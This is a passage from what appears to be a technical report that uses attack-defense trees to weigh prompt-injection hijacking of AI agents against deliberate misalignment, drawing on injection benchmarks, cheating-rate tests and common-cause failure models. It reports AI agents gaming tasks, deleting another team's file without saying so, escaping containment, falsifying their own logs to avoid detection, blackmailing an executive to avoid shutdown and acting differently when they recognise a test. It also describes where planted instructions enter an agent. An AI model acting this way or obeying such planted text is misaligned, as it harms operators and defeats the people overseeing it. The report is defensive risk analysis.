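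The email assistant gives a more extreme example. Under the minimum rule, the hijacking branch has the smaller of 0.5 and 0.04, which is 0.04. The OR gate takes the larger of 0.04 and 0.005, and the final AND gate takes the smaller of 0.04 and 0.8. The result is 0.04, set entirely by the probability that the assistant obeys a planted message. None of the three defenses changes that number:

- The recipient list lowers the channel's value from 0.8 to 0.2, which is still above 0.04.
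- The filter lowers the probability that a planted message arrives from 0.5 to 0.125, which is also above 0.04.
- The training lowers the misaligned branch, which was already the smaller of the two.

Even if the company bought all three defenses, the score would remain 0.04. In the probability calculation, however, buying all three reduces the risk of a leak from 2.0 percent to 0.12 percent.

Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that the rule directs engineers to the current bottleneck and keeps a company from paying twice for the same improvement. Those are reasonable aims, and their scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying them would have no clear meaning. But they also recommend human approval as a last resort for important medical actions, which makes sense only if a second layer has some value. Van hamme and colleagues recommend a separate review of all feasible routes, which would give the sandbox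 some credit because it removes one route.

The rule can hide most of the benefit of a layered design. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* recommends several independent controls for any agent in regular use, including a safety-trained model, filters on what tools return, sandboxed tools, complete logs and human review of irreversible actions, because each control should cover the failures of the others. A company that ranked these controls by their effect on the minimum would adopt the one that changes it and see no reason to add the rest.

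### Why detection matters more against an insider

Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately leave alerts, logs and audits out of their scores. These defenses help a company respond to an attack, but they don't make it harder for a single attack to succeed, which is what exploitability measures. For the malicious user, they list prompt monitoring as a defense but leave the score unchanged.

That choice matters little if an attack does all its damage at once. A planted message might make the assistant send out the whole customer list in one email, and an audit the next day can't get the list back. But a misaligned assistant can keep doing damage for months. Suppose it leaks one customer's record at a time and would do so ten times in a quarter if nobody stopped it. After each leak, a review of the logs has an even chance of exposing the assistant, and the company then switches it off. The reviews cut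 the expected loss from ten records to about two. They don't change the probability of at least one leak, so a tree with "a leak occurs" at the root would show no benefit from them.

The analyst can include detection in two ways. The root can measure how much data is lost, so that early discovery lowers its value. Alternatively, the analyst can add "nobody notices in time" as a condition the attack also requires, which works when monitoring is fast enough to stop the harm.

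*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) takes the second approach for an agent that no outsider directs. It models the July 2026 incident as a chain of five steps: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its containment, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has caused harm outside. All five must happen, so the probability of an incident is the product of the steps' probabilities. Ozer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of defenses.

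| Defenses | Simulated runs that end in an incident |
|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
| Strong isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorization | 0.30% |

Monitoring alone prevented more than half of the incidents, and isolation alone prevented a quarter. Monitoring is therefore the better of the two here, although it has no effect on the medical assistant's score.

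Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, so the percentages are not forecasts. Monitoring's advantage also comes partly from the model's design, in which monitoring affects two of the five steps (keeping access and avoiding detection) and isolation affects only the escape. They varied every coefficient by up to 25 percent in 300 different ways, and the full set of controls always ranked best and the weak controls always ranked worst. Ozer and colleagues do not report whether the order of monitoring and isolation also stayed the same.

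The finding that isolation performed poorly is more credible because the sandbox in the booking-service study had the same weakness. An agent blocked from one route can often use another, whether or not an outsider is directing it.

Monitoring also has a weakness against a misaligned agent, because the agent may try to hide. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that models in research settings have shown behavior that could help them avoid detection. According to METR figures reported by Ozer and colleagues, agents that tried to conceal their actions in the July incident falsified their own tool-call records in about 7 percent of attempts. A company should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them. If the agent can change them, an analyst should give the monitor a lower probability of success in the misaligned branch.

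### Weighing the cost of defense against the cost of attack

None of these rankings fully accounts for price. A company with a fixed budget wants the best protection it can buy, and Copae and colleagues calculate this for each possible budget with a Pareto front. The defender wants to spend little and to make the cheapest remaining attack expensive, and the Pareto front is the set of options where improving one of these goals would worsen the other.

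In one of their small examples, an attacker can choose between two attacks that cost 5 and 10. The defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8. There are four possible choices:

- Block nothing. The defender spends 0 and the attacker pays 5.
- Block the cheaper attack. The defender spends 4 and the attacker pays 10.
- Block the more expensive attack. The defender spends 8 and the attacker still pays 5.
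- Block both. The defender spends 12 and no attack remains, so the attacker's cost is infinite.

Blocking only the more expensive attack is wasteful, because blocking only the cheaper one has a lower defense cost and leaves a higher attack cost. The other three choices form the Pareto front. As pairs of defense cost and attack cost, they are (0, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞).

The larger example concerns a thief who wants money from a bank account and can use either a cash machine or online banking. The front is (0, 80), (20, 90) and (50, 140), where each pair gives the bank's spending on defenses and the thief's minimum cost. Without any defenses, the cheapest attack is to phish for the login details and make a transfer, for 80 units. Spending 20 on defenses raises the thief's cost by only 10, because the thief switches to the cash machine. Spending another 30 adds 50. A bank that looked only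 at the first purchase might conclude that defenses are hardly worth the money.

The order in which the bank should buy the two defenses depends on how the analyst counts the phishing step, which yields both the username and the password. If the analyst correctly counts it once, the prices imply that the bank should start with text-message confirmation of transfers, at 20. If the analyst mistakenly counts it twice, as if the thief had to phish separately for each, the front becomes (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165), and the first purchase is a cover for the cash machine's keypad, at 30.

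These fronts assume an attacker who sees the defenses, pays for each step and picks the cheapest attack that still works, which fairly describes a professional thief. But if both attacks in the small example cost a misaligned agent nothing, the defender's four choices lead to attack costs of 0, 0, 0 and infinity. The front shrinks to (0, 0) and (12, ∞), so the defender should either do nothing or block both attacks. Blocking only the cheaper attack, which was worthwhile against an outsider, is no longer on the front.

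A similar thing happens when the front compares the attacker's budget with the damage done. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) gives the example of a saboteur who wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door and planting a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000 of damage, because it also destroys the production robot. The front shows the factory's owner how much damage an attacker could do with a given budget. For an attacker with no costs, only the most damaging attack matters, so the analysis becomes a worst-case one.

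For a tree with both threats, the company can keep its own spending on one axis and put the probability of a leak on the other, so it doesn't have to put a price on the misaligned agent's attack. Suppose each of the three defenses for the email assistant costs €5,000 a quarter. The table shows the best purchase for each budget, using the same two estimates as before.

| Budget | Best choice if U is 0.005 | Leak probability | Best choice if U is 0.05 | Leak probability |
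|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | None | 2.0% | None | 5.5% |
| €5,000 | Recipient list | 0.50% | Recipient list | 1.4% |
| €10,000 | List and filter | 0.20% | List and training | 0.60% |
| €15,000 | All three | 0.12% | All three | 0.30% |

With a budget of €5,000 or €15,000, the company doesn't have to estimate how likely the assistant is to turn against it. It needs that estimate only when it can afford exactly two defenses.

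Prices can change this. A customer service assistant often writes to new customers, so someone has to keep the recipient list up to date, and some replies will arrive late. If this raises the cost of the list to €10,000, the company could buy both the filter and the training for the same money. Together they would reduce the leak probability to 0.48 percent at the lower estimate and 1.2 percent at the higher one, slightly lower than with the list in both cases. So two defenses that each work against one threat can beat one that works against both. The calculation assumes that the list works equally well against both threats, which may not hold for an agent that looks for ways around it.

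### Whether any published tree scores both threats

Every ranking of defenses against both threats so far comes from an invented example or from adding a misaligned agent to someone else's tree. No published tree appears to score both deliberate misalignment and prompt injection.

The closest existing studies each cover only one of the two threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi include ordinary computer attacks, attacks on the model and malicious prompts. In their trees, the model may misbehave because someone has tampered with it, but not because it acquired an unwanted aim in training. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) automatically generate diagrams of attack paths from a description of which agents exchange data, which tools they can use and which known weaknesses their models have. They applied this to a travel planner and an automatic email responder, and every path consists of steps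 that an attacker takes by exploiting a weakness. Ozer and colleagues leave out hijacking, since their agent acts on its own and nobody plants an instruction.

Broader reviews follow the same division. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and records 284 attacks on AI agents, 452 defenses and 660 claims that a particular defense works against a particular attack. It includes manipulation of an agent's goals but excludes ordinary model errors, and all eight of its categories describe malicious attacks. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 claims, or 42 percent. Even a ranking of defenses against injection alone would therefore depend heavily on untested claims.

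Work on misalignment usually has no scores. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method that safety engineers use to find how control over a system can fail. In one of its scenarios, an AI system has different goals from those its designer intended and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals. This would make a sensible branch in a tree, but the scenario appears in a descriptive table without a likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) helps explain why scores are missing. It treats engineering methods such as fault trees and the study of catastrophic risks from AI as separate traditions, and places misalignment in the second, which has few past cases to learn from.

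An analyst can't fill the gap by combining the existing results, because they use different scales. The booking service has a risk of 3, the medical assistant has an exploitability of 1.62, and the reward-hacking agent has an incident rate of 0.30 percent. The analyst could put the steps and defenses from these works into one tree, but would have to give every leaf a new value on a single scale.

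## Where the numbers for each threat come from

Researchers have tested many AI agents against prompt injection, so an analyst can usually find a measured rate for the leaf "the agent obeys a planted message". For the leaf "the agent tries to leak the records unprompted", the nearest measurements come from tests of cheating and a few staged tests of betrayal. Both sets of measurements need further work before they can go into a tree.

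### How AgentDojo measures a hijack

Many injection rates come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test collection that Costa and colleagues used for their data labels. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address.

The attacker's text is in something the agent reads while doing the user's task, such as an email. When the agent has finished, a short program checks the simulated environment to see whether the code has gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use an AI model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They combined 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals to get 629 cases. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

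A failed attack can mean that the agent resisted or that it was unable to do the attacker's task. AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injection.

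A low rate for a weak model is therefore poor evidence of resistance. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 7.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on a version of AgentDojo with 949 cases. Training the model on its own mistakes cut this to 1.3 percent. Because the model stayed competitive at the users' tasks, that drop is better evidence of resistance than the starting rate.

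The AgentDojo rate is the right kind of number for O, the second leaf of the email tree. O is the probability that the assistant obeys a planted message once it has arrived, and AgentDojo also tests assistants on planted messages that have already arrived.

### Why one model has several injection rates

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied whether random memory errors change how agents behave. For comparison, they ran three open models without these errors. They included an attack in the success rate only if the agent had received the injection and had done the user's task correctly, which removes many failures due to incompetence. Injections succeeded in 2.6 percent of these cases with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 32.7 percent with its predecessor Qwen3.6-27B, and 51.3 percent with IBM's Granite4.1-30B.

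If the other leaves of the email tree keep their invented values, these rates give leak probabilities of about 1.4, 13 and 21 percent per quarter. The choice of model can therefore matter more than any of the three defenses the company was considering.

Even for a single model, the attack success rate depends on the task and on where the attacker's text enters. Attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 31 percent of the time across AgentDojo but 57 percent of the time in the chat tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with identical text planted in either a tool's output or the description the agent reads to learn what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 percent of the time through the output and 74.6 percent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 percent through the output and 6.8 percent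 through the description.

In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer against attacks in a tool's output was less safe against attacks in the tool's description. Large gaps between a model's two rates were unusual, though, and testing only the tool's output understated the worse rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. A stranger's email reaches the assistant as tool output, so the analyst should use the tool-output rate for it. If the company installs a tool from an outside supplier, the tool's description needs its own leaf in the tree.

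The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In the 2024 tests, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. An average over all goals may therefore overstate the chance that an assistant emails out a customer's payment history.

For the leading commercial models, the developers' own figures are more current. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the results OpenAI reported in October 2026 for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. The email assistant faces indirect injections, so the relevant failure rate is 2.87 percent, not far from the invented 4 percent in the tree.

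Such figures will soon be less useful for comparing the safety of models. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too well to be told apart. A good score also covers only the attacks in the test, and new or repeated attacks can succeed more often.

### What a cheating rate measures

The broadest current measurement of agents that misbehave without an attacker comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one test, Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

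| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test therefore can't distinguish that model from several models ranked near it, though it clearly distinguishes the top of the table from the bottom.

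Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The deletion caused harm that the operator didn't want, but the agent did it to complete its assigned job.

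There are good reasons to treat such behavior as a sign of worse to come. Cawley (2026) takes this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the July 2026 incident fits it, since those agents broke into another company to get a better score. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

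Cheating can also carry over between tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents later cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

But Vaid's results also make it hard to treat cheating as a fixed trait of a model. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. To choose a number for the email assistant, an analyst would have to know which of these conditions its workplace resembles.

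Gray Swan's test measures how readily an agent cheats to finish a task, so a low cheating rate doesn't rule out deliberate harm. An agent that secretly wanted to pass customer records to an outsider might do all 25 tasks honestly, because none of them offered anything it wanted. Likewise, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8 percent doesn't mean that the model would leak records in most companies.

This is still useful because the email tree includes that behavior. In the earlier subtree, the assistant sent a customer's record to a forbidden tracing service to close an unsolvable case. The analyst can use a cheating rate as a first guess at how often the assistant takes such a shortcut. The rates for the two Claude models are close to the invented value of 5 percent. The guess is probably too high, since only some cheats would involve sending data out.

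Analysts shouldn't mix cheating rates from different testers, because the testers count different things. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, looks for agents that find the solution elsewhere and agents that game the grader. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that exceeds the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases.

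An injection rate also cannot substitute for a cheating rate. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect injection on Gray Swan's test, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company choosing a model for its email assistant may have to accept a higher risk from one threat to reduce the other.

### Staged betrayals

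A few tests stage something closer to deliberate harm. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published in June 2025. It put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Developers have since replaced all three models. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals.

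Newer models do much better in the same scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could send confidential files to a competitor. None of the 48 runs ended in the harmful action, though some blackmail runs hit a length limit partway through an apparent refusal. Even if all the runs came from one model, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

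Rubey and colleagues used scenarios from the 2025 study too, so their results put both threats side by side for the same three models.

| Model | Successful injections | Harmful actions in staged betrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 33.3% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 5.6% |

Granite has by far the worst injection rate but is tied for the lowest rate of harmful actions, which is more evidence that the two threats need to be measured separately.

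A more recent test followed the July incident closely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which AI models simulated the whole environment, so the agent could attack targets outside its task without harming anyone. GPT-6 Astra attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the safety classifiers that would normally block these attacks. That is the right choice for an attack-defense tree, because the leaf should describe what the agent attempts and the classifier belongs in the tree as a separate defense.

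### From a test rate to a leaf

Each rate in the table is conditional on a situation that the testers staged, and a company's assistant may rarely encounter it. The rates for Qwen3.8-27B, 5.6 percent for betrayal and 2.6 percent for hijacking, therefore don't show that a company running the model should worry more about betrayal than about hijacking.

To get the probability for a quarter, the analyst has to multiply the test rate by the probability that the situation arises:

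P(harmful behavior) = P(situation arises) × P(harmful behavior, given the situation)

Both probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a planted message arrives in half of all quarters, as before, and that in one quarter out of a thousand the assistant learns it will be replaced and finds something to use against the person responsible.

| | Hijacking | Staged betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the test | 0.026 | 0.056 |
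| Probability that the situation arises in a quarter | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the behavior in a quarter | 0.013 | 0.000056 |

Hijacking is now more than 200 times as likely as betrayal. For the two to be equally likely, the conditions for betrayal would have to arise in about 23 percent of quarters (0.013 / 0.056), which seems far too frequent for a customer service inbox.

The same arithmetic can change how models compare. A company that uses Granite (51.3 percent rate) but receives a planted message in one quarter out of a hundred has a 0.5 percent chance of a hijack in any given quarter. That is lower than the 1.3 percent for Qwen3.8-27B in the table.

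The second column covers only one route to misalignment. A complete estimate would add up the probabilities of a leak from every situation that might lead the assistant to leak records, and a common situation with a low leak rate can add more to the total than a rare one with a high rate. If an unsolvable case arises in a tenth of quarters and the assistant responds by leaking records 0.5 percent of the time, the probability of a leak from this situation is 0.0005 per quarter, about nine times the figure for betrayal.

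The probability that a situation arises is harder to find than the test rate. For hijacking, the company could estimate it by counting the planted instructions it finds in its mail archive, though it would miss well-hidden ones. It could also check the test rate by sending its own assistant harmless test injections. For misalignment, the company would have to know which situations to look for before it could count them.

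User reports help an analyst decide which branches to draw, but they don't provide probabilities for those branches. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents, including 237 labeled as unauthorized access and 49 as misuse of credentials. The project rates 121 of the reports (3.4 percent) as severe. Nobody knows how many agents were at work or how many incidents went unreported, and an analyst can't turn a count of incidents into a probability without also counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

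### Models that recognize a test

Multiplying by the right frequency still gives a wrong estimate if the agent behaves differently in a test than at work. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so something else may explain part of the gap.

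Models have come to recognize tests more often since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

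An analyst can't correct the measured rate without knowing whether it is too high or too low. A model trying to look trustworthy would behave better in a test, making the rate too low, while one that takes the scenario for fiction might play the villain the plot seems to call for, making the rate too high. A model may also have seen published scenarios in training, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, though a model can still recognize a test it has never seen.

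An agent's recognition that it is being tested can distort an injection test too, for example if an unconvincing simulated inbox makes the agent more cautious. But a merely gullible agent has no reason to hide its gullibility, while an agent with an aim its operator doesn't want may have a strong reason to behave well until the test is over. The bias is therefore likely to be worse in tests for misalignment, and worst for the agents that matter most.

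### A rate and a single unknown fact

The two leaves also differ in what their probabilities mean. Planted messages arrive in some quarters and not in others, so if the company estimates a 0.5 probability of one arriving in a given quarter, it can compare that estimate with its records after a few years. This particular model either has a harmful aim or doesn't when the company installs it, so the probability for that leaf describes how unsure the company is.

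The tree's value for an unprompted attempt was 0.005. This could describe a model that generally behaves well but has a new 0.5 percent chance of misbehaving every quarter. It could also describe a 1 percent chance that the model has a harmful aim, together with a 50 percent chance each quarter that such a model acts on it, since 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. For a single quarter, the calculation is the same under both interpretations.

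Over five years, or 20 quarters, the two descriptions give very different results:

1. If the risk is new each quarter, the probability of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent.
2. If everything depends on one fact, the probability can't exceed 1 percent, because in the other 99 percent of cases the model has no such aim and never tries.

A year without attempts also changes the company's estimate by a different amount under each description. If the model has a harmful aim, the chance of four quarters without an attempt is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. After such a year, the probability that the model has the aim falls from 1 percent to about 0.06 percent. Under the first description, the estimate would hardly change, because a 0.5 percent risk usually produces no attempts in four quarters.

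This is reassuring only if a harmful model would probably have acted by now. A model that waits for a better opportunity also produces quiet years. And when the company installs a new model, the question starts afresh, while the flow of planted messages continues as before. (The distinction matters even more for a company that runs many copies of one model, because they all share the same fact.)

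More testing helps with both kinds of uncertainty, but its limits differ. A tester needs about 600 runs without a failure to support a claim that a rate is below 0.5 percent. That is practical for injections, but for a harmful aim, 600 clean runs are convincing only if the test would have revealed the aim.

### Ratings, scores and ranges

Since measured rates are missing or hard to convert, analysts often use substitutes, the simplest of which is an expert's rating in words, like those in the booking-service tree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also uses words to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which the company raised from "very low" to "low" that September.

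Anthropic made this change because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. A reader who saw only the two ratings might conclude that the company had measured more misbehavior. Ratings in words can rank risks and record a change of mind, but they don't show whether a danger is more frequent or just less well understood. Multiplying "low" by "moderate" also requires a table that defines the result, like the one Van hamme and colleagues wrote.

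Nagaraja and Bahsi used CVSS scores for their medical assistant. When the public catalog of software flaws had no match for an attack on a language model, they scored the step using assumptions that they wrote down, so some of the scores are less exact than they look. They also cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS scores vary too little between attacks on language models to be informative. They respond that differences appear once an analyst combines the scores along a whole path.

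That answer is reasonable for ranking an outsider's routes into the medical assistant. But it doesn't improve the numbers on individual leaves, and a score for how easy an attack is doesn't measure how often anyone will try it. The catalog is of little use for a misaligned agent, because the agent can do harm with permissions that work as intended.

A range is often the most honest substitute for a single probability. Suppose the company puts the probability of a hijack in a quarter between 0.1 and 5 percent, and that of an unprompted attempt between 0.01 and 1 percent. A higher value on either leaf can only raise the leak probability, so the analyst needs only two calculations, one with both low values and one with both high values. If a channel is open 80 percent of the time, the leak probability is between about 0.09 and 4.8 percent.

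The top of this range is more than 50 times the bottom, so a single figure such as 2.0 percent would mislead the company's board. The estimates are still good enough to choose a first defense. If the three defenses work as well as assumed earlier, the recipient list leaves less risk than the injection filter or conduct training for every combination of values in the two ranges. The gap is smallest when hijacking is at its lowest value and misalignment at its highest, where the list leaves a risk of about 0.22 percent and the training 0.24 percent.

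The ranges don't show whether the filter or the training should come second. To decide, the company should first try to narrow the range for hijacking, because it can do that by counting messages in its own mail.

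## What happens when steps are not independent

An attack-defense tree can give a wrong total even when its leaves are measured well, because the probability rules at its gates assume that the leaves are independent. In a tree for AI agents, however, the same step may appear in two branches, two defenses may have the same weakness, and a hundred assistants may be copies of one model. The resulting error can be too small to notice, or it can make a defense look several times better than it is.

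### One step in two branches

The email tree so far contains the open channel only once, above both threats. An analyst who draws the two branches separately would put the channel in each of them. The records would then leak if a hijack and an open channel coincide, or if an unprompted attempt and an open channel coincide. Both drawings permit exactly the same leaks, but the bottom-up calculation gives them different probabilities. Suppose the hijack, the unprompted attempt and the open channel each have a probability of 0.5:

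- With the channel in both branches, each branch has the value 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the OR rule gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375.
- With the channel drawn once, the OR rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the two threats together, and the AND rule gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

The correct value is 0.375. The higher figure comes from counting one channel as two, as if the second could still be open when the first is closed.

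At the values used earlier (0.02 for a hijack, 0.005 for an unprompted attempt and 0.8 for the channel), counting the channel as two independent steps raises the result only from 1.992 to 1.994 percent. The error is larger when the leaf values are high, so it matters most in worst-case calculations. If the probability of a hijack is 0.5 and the assistant is certain to try on its own, counting the channel twice gives a leak probability of 0.88, which is impossible because the channel is open with a probability of only 0.8.

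Counting the same step twice under an AND gate makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose the assistant needs the same network connection to look up a record and to send it out, and the connection works half the time. An analyst who enters the connection under both steps multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25, which is half the true probability that the connection works for both.

Repeated steps also distort costs, as the phishing step did in the earlier bank example. In a talk on attack trees, Fila (2020) gives the example of a thief who needs a username and a password for online banking. Guessing the username costs 20 and guessing the password costs 300, while phishing costs 100 and yields both. Logging in and making the transfer costs 5. The bottom-up calculation uses the cheapest way to get each item, which is guessing for the username and phishing for the password, so the total is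 20 + 100 + 5 = 125. But phishing for the password also yields the username, so the real minimum is 100 + 5 = 105. The calculation misses this because it discards phishing as a source of the username before it reaches the AND gate.

Before correcting anything, the analyst has to decide whether two leaves with the same name represent one event. Fila calls them clones if they represent the same instance of an action. According to Kordy and Widel (2018), some earlier papers assumed that trees had no repeated labels, and others treated the repeats as separate goals. Bossuat and Kordy give formal guidelines for trees with repeated labels in *Evil Twins*. In the email tree, one leaf is right if the company's settings keep the channel open or closed for the whole quarter. If the settings change every week, the channel's state may differ between a hijack in January and an unprompted attempt in March,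 and two leaves would be more accurate.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram avoids double counting by settling each leaf only once. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, and every route through it ends in 1 (a leak) or 0 (no leak). The email tree needs three questions:

1. Is the channel open? If not, the route ends in 0.
2. If the channel is open, does an outsider hijack the assistant? If so, the route ends in 1.
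3. If there is no hijack, does the assistant try to leak the records unprompted? The route ends in 1 if it does and in 0 if it doesn't.

Two routes end in a leak. The first, an open channel and a hijack, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second, an open channel, no hijack and an unprompted attempt, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Both routes cannot occur in the same quarter, so the analyst can add their probabilities to get 0.375. This result does not depend on how many times the channel appears in the original tree.

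The diagram can become very large. A tree with 30 leaves has more than a billion combinations of yes and no, and in the worst case the diagram grows at a similar rate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding a minimal attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, so a method that is fast for every such tree is very unlikely to exist. In practice, the diagrams are usually compact because identical parts can be merged. The analyst can also calculate any part of the tree that connects to the rest at only one point, then enter the result as a single value, like the hijack in the three questions above. Copae and colleagues used decision diagrams for trees that include defenses and tested them on random trees with up to 325 nodes. Fila and Widel (2019) caution that such translations can still require much more computation than the bottom-up calculation.

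Some calculations don't need a diagram. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that repeated steps cause no errors if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, as when a rule takes the larger or smaller of two numbers. This applies to minimum skill and to the scores for the booking service and the medical assistant. But the same property is why a second, equally strong layer of defense didn't change those scores.

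### Defenses with a common weakness

A decision diagram corrects the arithmetic for a step that the analyst knows is shared. It doesn't help when two leaves have different names but fail for the same reason.

Suppose the company runs two filters against planted messages, and each misses 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the messages get past both. But if neither filter can read text inside an image, every message that hides its instructions in a picture gets past both.

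Engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators. Their simplest remedy is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β of the failures has a common cause that disables all the components at once, and the rest occur separately:

Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q

If a fifth of each filter's misses have a common cause, β is 0.2. The common cause makes both filters miss with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and each filter misses by itself with probability 0.08. The probability that both miss is therefore about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, more than two and a half times the probability for independent filters.

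The analyst can represent this dependence in an ordinary tree by adding a leaf for the common cause. Both filters miss a message if the common cause occurs, OR if the first misses it separately AND the second misses it separately.

With the extra leaf, the tree also shows that a third filter of the same kind would achieve little. It would reduce the joint miss rate to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05 percent, whereas three independent filters would miss only 0.1 percent. The rate stays above 2 percent however many such filters the company adds, so the money would be better spent on a defense that can read images.

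According to a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, plant operators have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models. The beta factor's main weakness is that it ignores partial failures, such as two pumps out of three. The NRC's own models use records of past failures to calculate how often exactly one, two or three components failed at once. The handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when there is little information about common causes, which is the usual situation with AI defenses. For a pair of components, the beta factor leaves nothing out, because there are no partial combinations.

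Engineers look for common causes of failure in components' operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. According to the handbook, a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. Even different designs can share a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and by steam turbines failed because of the same kind of packing.

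Two AI filters from different companies could likewise have been trained on much the same text. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for AI guardrails, includes a common-cause term similar to the beta factor. It warns that layers "fail together" if they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure.

### How often AI judges miss the same action

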